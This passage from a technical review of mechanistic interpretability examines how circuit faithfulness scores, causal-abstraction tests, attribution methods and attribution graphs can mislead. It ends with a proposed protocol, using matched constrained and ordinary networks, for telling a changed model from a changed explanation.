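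An implementation-dependent explanation should report such differences. A circuit can also be unique if it is defined precisely enough. In each of five models with GPT-2's architecture, He and colleagues found that exactly one of all possible pairs of heads passed their test. Their test leaves the rest of the network running normally, whereas Chen and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to zero and counted connections instead of heads. Whether a task has one circuit or many therefore depends partly on how a circuit is defined.

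### What a circuit's score measures

The usual faithfulness score for a circuit is the share of the model's performance that remains when the rest of the model is ablated. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports new scores for a well-known GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, which its discoverers had scored at 87%. Reasonable changes to the procedure, such as ablating connections instead of whole components, gave scores from below 0% to above 100%.

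Even the order of averaging can change the result. Suppose the model prefers the right name by 1 point on one prompt and by 10 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 2 and by 5. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 7/11, or 64%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 50%, which average 125%.

The choice of ablation also determines which components count as unused. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the letters. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, and the connection counts as a dummy. Setting the activation to zero destroys the position information, so the connection counts as essential. Both results are valid, because swapping in activations from another input identifies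 the parts that carry what varies between inputs, while zeroing identifies all the parts the program needs.

Scores also vary with the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 on each prompt and found a standard deviation of about half the mean. Fast gradient estimates were noisier. When they repeatedly resampled the prompts and searched again, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Changing the search settings could reduce the overlap almost to zero. Some of these circuits were poor explanations anyway, which makes their instability less worrying. For one Llama model, the circuits for indirect object identification had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on roughly 70% or more of prompts.

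Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two circuits also does better on a standard score. The score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the model's when activations outside the circuit are replaced with those from other prompts. The researchers compared pairs of equally large circuits from the same search method and checked which one more often gave the model's answer on new prompts (or the correct answer, for one of the four tasks). The worse circuit scored better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

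These errors were mostly small. The circuit with the better score lost an average of 0.9 to 2 percentage points, or one or two prompts in a test set of 100, so chance probably accounts for some of the reversals. A circuit can also match the model's probabilities better and still give the model's top answer slightly less often. Setting activations outside the circuit to zero raised the error rates to between 38% and 44%. But the researchers still measured behaviour with activations from other prompts, so those higher rates partly reflect disagreement between two kinds of ablation.

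Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to the ablation, which gives the circuit's components unfamiliar inputs. For 100 wrong rankings that had persisted on new prompts, they restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, including on prompts they hadn't used to choose that restoration.

### Certifying a claim before making it

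One repair is to test narrower claims with known error rates. He and colleagues found that when a claim about circuit size was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts still supported it 38% of the time. Their alternative keeps running interventions until the evidence is strong enough to limit the chance of a false claim to 5%. Circuits closer to the threshold need more interventions, and halving the distance roughly quadruples the number.

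The researchers need only one example to show that some set of at most three heads is enough, but they have to rule out every smaller set to show that none of those is enough. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of 223 claims that such a set exists, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each claim. Ruling out every pair of heads took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. These certificates account for sampling error, but they don't show that a set is unique, since a second set of heads may work just as well.

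### Axioms for whole algorithms

A set of components is still not an explanation of what they do. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms for interpretations that describe a network as a readable program. The network and the program must have the same number of steps. One function, $\alpha_i$, translates the network's activations after step $i$ into the program's concepts, and another, $\gamma_i$, translates concepts back into activations. There are four requirements:

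| Axiom | What must match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's state after step $i$ and the program's state after running from the start |
| Component equivalence | The network's state after step $i$ and the result of applying the program's step $i$ to the network's previous state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's output before and after the program replaces its first $i$ steps |
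| Component replaceability | The network's output before and after the program replaces step $i$ alone |

Each must hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on typical inputs. If $s_i(x)$ is the network's activation after step $i$ and $h_i$ is the program's step, component equivalence is

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(s_i(x))=h_i\big(\alpha_{i-1}(s_{i-1}(x))\big)\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

The prefix axioms are necessary because errors can accumulate across steps. If each of ten steps fails on a different 5% of inputs, every step passes at $\varepsilon=0.05$, but the whole program may be wrong on half of them.

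These axioms are claims about one network, unlike the axioms for attribution methods, and researchers check them by counting failures. If none occur in 1,000 random inputs, the error rate is below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a transformer trained to decide whether small logical formulas can be true. In their interpretation, the first layers split the formula into clauses and the later ones test different assignments of true and false to the variables.

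The axioms require much more than a good faithfulness score, because the intermediate steps have to match as well as the output. But Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary and perhaps not sufficient. The exhaustive search by Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of XOR interpretations that satisfied something very close to component equivalence with no errors.

### Can every network implement every algorithm?

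The axioms also depend on which translations we allow. So does causal abstraction, a widely used framework in which a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. To test this, we take a variable's value from one input, write it into the network's activations for another input, and check whether the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

If the translation can be any function, the test becomes almost trivial. Suppose a network computes XOR and one of its layers is a single number $h$, equal to 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the inputs $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ respectively. The later layers turn these values into the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0.

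One algorithm keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ as separate variables and compares them at the end. A lookup table can translate between $h$ and these two variables. If we take $x_1$ from $(1,0)$ and write it into the run on $(0,1)$, the algorithm's state becomes $(1,1)$, the table gives $h=3$, and the network outputs 0, as predicted. Every other swap also gives the predicted output.

A second algorithm first computes $u$ ("$x_1$ but not $x_2$") and $v$ ("$x_2$ but not $x_1$"), then outputs 1 if either is 1. This algorithm also fits perfectly, using a different table. Some swaps produce $u=v=1$, a state that no real input produces, but the table can assign it any unused value of $h$ that the later layers turn into 1.

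The same construction works whenever a layer has a different activation for every input and enough spare activations lead to each output. Such a network then implements every algorithm that computes its function. Passing the test is no evidence of which one it uses, because the lookup table performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

Researchers usually look for a variable in a few neurons or along a direction in activation space, rather than using an arbitrary table. No single direction could hold two independent variables in the way that $h$ does here. Restrictions like these make the test meaningful, but the conclusion then relies on an assumption about how networks store information. The restrictions may also be too weak. Méloux and colleagues allowed only sets of neurons and ranges of activation, and still found 159 perfect translations for two XOR algorithms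 in one small network.

Testing on new inputs is another safeguard. A table filled in case by case can't predict anything about inputs it doesn't list, so a translation that predicts the effects of swaps on unseen inputs must have captured some regularity. With enough data, however, a powerful translation could learn the algorithm even if the network doesn't implement it. Running the same procedure on a network with random weights would help reveal this.

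### Comparing families of circuits

Having several valid circuits matters less if they all lead to the same answer to the question at hand. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Similarly, someone asking whether a network uses a watermark could accept any of several valid circuits, provided that all of them include the watermark or all leave it out.

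This suggests comparing whole families of circuits instead of single ones. Under a criterion called interpretive equivalence, two interpretations are the same if all their possible implementations are equivalent. Researchers can't list every implementation of a task in a large model, but they can sample some by repeating the search with different prompts and seeds. The variation within a family then provides a baseline for comparing families. If repeated searches under one condition overlap by only 0.5, an overlap of 0.5 between circuits for two conditions is little evidence that the conditions differ.

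Overlap can still mislead when components are interchangeable, so it is better to compare what the circuits do. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on the words used to find the others and found that the apparent specialization by word frequency had little effect on performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. In those models, the circuits differed in both function and structure.

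## Using interventions and circuits to tell a changed model from a changed explanation

To find out what a requirement does to a model, we can train networks with and without it, then compare how they work inside. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) did much of this with a small transformer in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*. They forced every layer to respect the symmetries of the task, rather than penalizing the model's explanations, and the weights became simple enough to read as an algorithm.

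### An algorithm read from the weights

The transformer learns to classify points from examples. Each prompt contains 64 points, each with seven features and one of three labels, followed by an unlabelled test point. Every class has a hidden direction, and a point belongs to the class whose direction it is most aligned with. The directions change from prompt to prompt, so the transformer has to work out the classes from the examples.

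Reordering the features in the same way for every point doesn't change the right answer, and renaming the classes only renames it. Ordinary training doesn't force a transformer to treat the seven features alike internally, however. Lutz and colleagues therefore shuffled the hidden coordinates inside each layer during training. Let $Z_\ell$ be the table of hidden values entering layer $\ell$, with a row for each point and a column for each feature and label. The next table is

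$$Z_{\ell+1}=Z_\ell+\mathrm{Attn}(Z_\ell P_\ell)\,P_\ell^{\top}.$$

$P_\ell$ shuffles the feature columns among themselves and the label columns among themselves. $P_\ell^{\top}$ restores the original column order after the attention layer. The procedure draws new shuffles for every layer and every prompt.

A fixed shuffle would not change what the layer computes. If feature 1 always arrived in column 4, training could store its weights in row 4. But when the order keeps changing, the layer needs weights that work in any order.

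Each layer depends on two 10×10 matrices, one that determines which points attend to which and one that determines what they copy. A matrix that treats all features alike and all labels alike can contain at most six different numbers: two for the features (one for each feature's link to itself and one for links between different features), two for the labels, and one for each direction between features and labels. In the trained network, links between different features, and between features and labels, were close to zero, and two numbers were enough to summarize each matrix.

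The result is a short update rule. Write $X$ for the features of the 64 examples and $Y$ for their labels, centred so that each row sums to zero. Each layer computes

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\alpha XX^{\top}+\gamma YY^{\top}\big),\qquad X\leftarrow X+\alpha' AX,\qquad Y\leftarrow Y+\gamma' AY .$$

The softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. For each example, the largest weights go to examples with similar features and the same label, and its own features and label then shift in the direction of the weighted average. The test point follows the same rule but starts with a label of zero, so at first only its features matter. Its label then shifts in the direction of the labels of similar examples, so examples of that class get more weight in later layers. A five-layer network applies the rule five times, with a separate set of four numbers for each layer.

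Lutz and colleagues then compared the constrained networks with ordinary ones. Over 10,000 tasks, the probabilities that the two kinds of network gave to the correct class matched with an $R^2$ above 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match, after averaging over five training runs. The rank correlation was above 0.95 for the gradients with respect to the test point and about 0.8 for the measure of which examples the output was most sensitive to. A constrained network and an ordinary one were about as similar as two ordinary networks from different training runs. The short rule matched the ordinary network's outputs with an $R^2$ of about 0.9.

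### Does the ordinary network use the same algorithm?

Lutz and colleagues conclude that the constraint changes how the weights express the algorithm but not the algorithm itself. Their comparisons can't establish this, because outputs and input gradients depend only on the function a network computes. Two networks that computed the same function by different algorithms would match perfectly on all three measures. Averaging over five runs also hides differences between individual networks, so the figure of 0.98 describes what the runs have in common.

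Good classifiers will also agree to some extent because they are solving the same problem. Logistic regression would be a useful control, since it had comparable accuracy and works by a known, different method. If its probabilities also matched the transformer's with an $R^2$ of 0.9, that level of match would be weak evidence about the transformer's algorithm.

Lutz and colleagues suggest that an ordinary transformer's weights may look messy because it runs the same algorithm in arbitrary coordinates, perhaps rotated from layer to layer. This architecture makes that unlikely. The hidden state starts as the raw features and labels, and each layer adds its output to it. No weights act on the values that bypass the layer, so a layer that rotated the coordinates would add values in the new coordinates to values in the old ones. The irregular weights therefore probably reflect real differences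 in what the layers compute, even if those differences barely affect the output.

The rule correctly predicts that unlabelled points help, because they show where the clusters are. With eight labelled examples per prompt, a transformer's accuracy rose from about 75% to over 80% as Lutz and colleagues added unlabelled points, and the gain disappeared when they replaced those points with noise. But any other algorithm that uses clusters would lead to the same prediction.

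A more direct test would join the two networks. We could use one set of prompts to fit a linear map from the ordinary network's hidden state to the constrained network's at the same layer. On new prompts, we would run the ordinary network up to that layer, map its state, and run the rest of the constrained network on the result. If both networks run the same algorithm, this hybrid should give the same answers as either network, and an edit to the ordinary network's state should have the same effect whichever network completes the computation. The map has to be simple, because an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm appear to fit.

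### High scores by a different route

Looking inside the network can also expose a bad explanation of a model that hasn't changed. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) searched directly for the pixel ranking that scores best on the insertion test, with the network's weights frozen. Their method optimizes a series of masks, each revealing everything the previous one did and more, and averages them into a heat map.

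This search achieved the highest insertion scores in every network tested, but its heat maps were scattered and noisy. It could get a network to predict the target class from an all-black image.

To see how the partly revealed images produced their scores, Zhang and McMillan looked for the internal channels that supported the prediction on the full image. In a late layer of the network, they switched off one channel at a time, always the one whose loss lowered the class probability most, until the probability fell below half its original value. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off and computed

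$$\rho=\frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}} .$$

For the optimized heat maps, $\rho$ was about 0.79 to 0.82. Removing these channels cut the full image's probability by more than half but cut the insertion score by only about a fifth. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting, meaning that the model reaches the right class on the partial images through features that its original prediction relied on much less.

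Such a heat map correctly predicts what happens in the insertion test but is misleading about why the network classified the original image as it did. To prevent this, Zhang and McMillan blocked any step of the search that would push a hidden activation further from its value on the original image. With this constraint, the heat maps again depended on the original channels and kept much of their insertion score.

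A high $\rho$ isn't conclusive, because the search for channels stops at half the probability and may miss others that also supported the original prediction. $\rho$ is more useful for comparing explanations of the same network than as an absolute measure.

One could apply the same check to the ranking loss of Jiao and colleagues, which rewards a network for recognising partly blacked-out images. A network could lower this loss by developing a separate route for such images, which would improve its insertion score without changing how it classifies whole photographs. If so, $\rho$ should rise during training.

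### Explaining a probe and predicting the model

Attribution methods that agree with each other can still fail to predict the effects of interventions. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this on a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of GPT-2's seventh layer with 32,768 latents. They trained a probe to predict from the latents whether a film review was positive, then used three attribution methods to divide credit for the probe's output among the latents.

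They next changed the latents one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much each edit shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations between the attributions and these effects for 116 latents, using a probe with one hidden layer.

| Method | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
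| Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

None of the correlations for direction was statistically significant, yet the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods can't replace testing against interventions.

That conclusion is sound, but the correlations could be low even if the attribution methods work well. The scores explain the probe's output, but they are compared with the effects of the edits on GPT-2's output. A probe can use information that GPT-2 ignores when it chooses between the two words, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could correlate poorly with those effects. Measuring how the same edits change the probe's output would show whether the low correlations come from the attribution methods or from the difference between the probe and GPT-2.

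Averaging the scores over sentences also makes their signs unreliable. For a linear probe, Xie and Al-Moubayed show that a latent's average score equals its weight times the difference between its mean in the evaluated sentences and its mean in the reference sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly due to chance, and its sign is almost unrelated to the latent's effect. The probe's raw weights avoid this problem and had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. Scores for individual sentences also predicted direction better than the averages did.

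### When the sums are right but the predictions are not

Completeness has a counterpart inside the network, called conservation. In a graph that shows which earlier features produced a later one, the earlier features' contributions should add up to the later feature's value. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) checked this property in models that generate images by gradually removing noise.

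They first trained transcoders, which are wide layers with few active features that imitate the model's own MLP blocks. To trace one feature, they froze the attention patterns and part of the normalization at their values for that input. The remaining computation is linear, so the feature's value before its activation function is exactly the sum of the contributions to it, apart from a constant. In the actual graphs, the sum is slightly off because the procedure drops very small contributions.

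A graph that passes this check can still be wrong about the original model, where attention can change. Mazur and colleagues therefore selected 30 influential features from each graph, removed them one at a time from the original model, and measured the effect on the other 29. They compared these effects with the influences in the graph. The table gives medians.

| Model and target | Conservation error | Rank correlation with ablations |
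|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell], text features | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], image features | 6.5% | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1[dev], image features | 20.3% | 0.64 |
| SD3.5-medium, image features | 42.6% | 0.57 |

The graphs with the smallest conservation error had the lowest correlation with ablations. SD3.5-medium's error was ten times as large, yet its graphs ranked the effects about equally well. Most of the large percentage errors occur where the total is small, because the same absolute gap is then a larger share of it.

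The sum also includes error terms for what the transcoders failed to reproduce and what the search left unexplored. In the final graphs for image features in FLUX.1[schnell], identified features accounted for an average of 46% of the total and error terms for 30%. For text features, the figures were 84% and 3.5%. The text graphs were more complete by both measures but less accurate about the order of the ablation effects.

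Mazur and colleagues also tested whether their graphs could guide edits. The model often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. Suppressing the "red" feature gave the requested colour in 56% of images across eight such prompts, and suppressing three more features from its graph raised this to 82%. To check whether suppressing any extra features would help as much, they replaced the three with others that were often active at the same time as "red". This gave the right colour in 77% of images, which was not significantly different. But it destroyed the object in 22% of images, compared with 14% for the graph's features, so the graph's main advantage was that its edits did less damage.

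### Training the mechanism itself

Researchers can also train a network so that its mechanism is easier to find. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The smallest circuits found for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with a similar training loss. Each circuit could perform its task with the rest of the network fixed at its average activation. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

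One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron detects the opening mark, and another records which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output.

Another circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text to track how deeply lists are nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The complete model did make these mistakes, so a prediction based on the circuit held outside the task used to find it. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes, which suggests but doesn't prove that they share the mechanism.

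Part of the difference in circuit size may come from the coordinates. The search removes individual neurons and channels, so a dense model that spreads one quantity over many neurons will seem to have a large circuit even if the computation is simple. It could help to translate activations between the dense model and a sparse one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with simple maps that do this in both directions. During training, they ran hybrids that switched from one model to the other partway through, and penalized them for departing from the dense model's output. Comparing the two outputs is close to the test that the symmetrized transformer needs. But training already pushed these outputs to match, so edits that the training didn't use would give stronger evidence.

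Madsen and colleagues train a language model on the interventions that define its attributions. A word's score is the drop in the model's output when a mask replaces the word. Masking single words can't test these scores, which are exact by definition in that case. A real test is to mask two words at once, because the combined effect may differ from the sum of their scores.

Their model, Steerling-8B, also passes its hidden state through a layer of named concepts just before the output. The score for each possible next word is then a sum of contributions from the concepts plus a remainder, so removing a concept changes the score by exactly that concept's contribution. This guarantee covers only the final step, not how the network computed the concept's value. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a variable labelled "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender.

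### Comparing matched models

These experiments suggest a way to find out what a consistency penalty has done:

1. **Train matched pairs.** For each of several random seeds, train one network with the penalty and one without, using the same starting weights and the same order of examples. Tune them to similar accuracy. Add a third network with a penalty that only makes the function smoother, since smoothness alone can improve faithfulness.
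2. **Measure consistency.** Use new inputs, and include at least one attribution method that the penalty didn't use.
3. **Test other interventions.** Before training, choose interventions that the penalty won't involve. Measure how well each network's explanations predict their effects, compared with random scores on the same network.
4. **Swap the explanations.** Use the ordinary network's explanations to predict interventions on its constrained partner, and the reverse.
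5. **Compare circuits.** Run the same search several times on every network, and compare the difference that the penalty makes with the difference between seeds.

The swap distinguishes the two models that satisfied the equal-credit penalty in different ways. For Model B, the original scores of $(1, 0)$ predict the effects of removing a feature to within 0.01, while the new scores of $(½, ½)$ are off by 0.49. For Model A, the new scores are exact and the original ones are off by 0.5. If the original scores still predict these effects, that is a sign that the model has barely changed.

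For circuits, a simple measure is

$$R=\frac{\text{average distance between constrained and ordinary networks}}{\text{average distance between ordinary networks}},$$

where both averages compare networks with different seeds. If $R$ is close to 1, the penalty changed the circuits no more than retraining would have. The distance can't be the overlap between lists of components, because unit 7 in one training run has no particular connection with unit 7 in another. It could instead compare the sizes of the smallest working circuits, the share of the effect in each layer, or the input features that the circuits need.

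Networks trained from different seeds can vary as much as the language models of He and colleagues did, so a difference of two attention heads between one constrained network and one ordinary network would be weak evidence that the penalty had an effect. The number of pairs also matters for the other measurements. If the penalty had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and the chance of all pairs differing in the same direction would be one in 16 with five pairs and one in 32 with six.

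### Reading the results

The table assumes that consistency rose and accuracy stayed about the same. The first two columns describe how well explanations predict the effects of interventions on the constrained network, relative to how well the ordinary network's explanations do so for the ordinary network.

| New explanations | Old explanations | Circuits changed more than between seeds | Likely meaning |
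|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Worse | Yes | The model changed, and its explanations became more faithful |
| Equally good | Worse | Yes | The model changed, and its explanations kept up, as with Model A |
| Better | Equally good | No | The model works as before, but training removed small ripples that had distorted its attributions |
| Equally good | Equally good | Yes | The model computes much the same function in a different way |
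| Equally good | Equally good | No | The consistency is cosmetic |
| Worse | Equally good | No | The consistency is cosmetic and the new explanations mislead, as with Model B |
| Worse | Worse | Yes | The model changed, and its explanations no longer track it |

Faithfulness scores alone would not distinguish the second row from the fifth. Model A's explanations were perfect both before and after training, so its score didn't rise. A "no" in the third column is weaker evidence than a "yes", because too few seeds or a crude distance measure can hide a real change.

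Researchers have carried out most of the steps. Lutz and colleagues trained constrained and ordinary networks several times and compared the difference between the two kinds with the difference between ordinary runs, but they measured behaviour rather than circuits. Gao and colleagues compared circuits from models with and without a constraint at a similar training loss. Akter and colleagues tested a heat-map penalty using interventions that were not part of its loss, but with only one seed. Guo and colleagues came closest to the swap by checking whether a model's explanations fitted its current behaviour or the original model's behaviour.

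Four parts of this method are inferences from this work, not findings: combining these steps, swapping attributions between partners, using the ratio $R$, and reading the results as in the table. The swap is the easiest to try first, because anyone who already has both networks can do it without further training.
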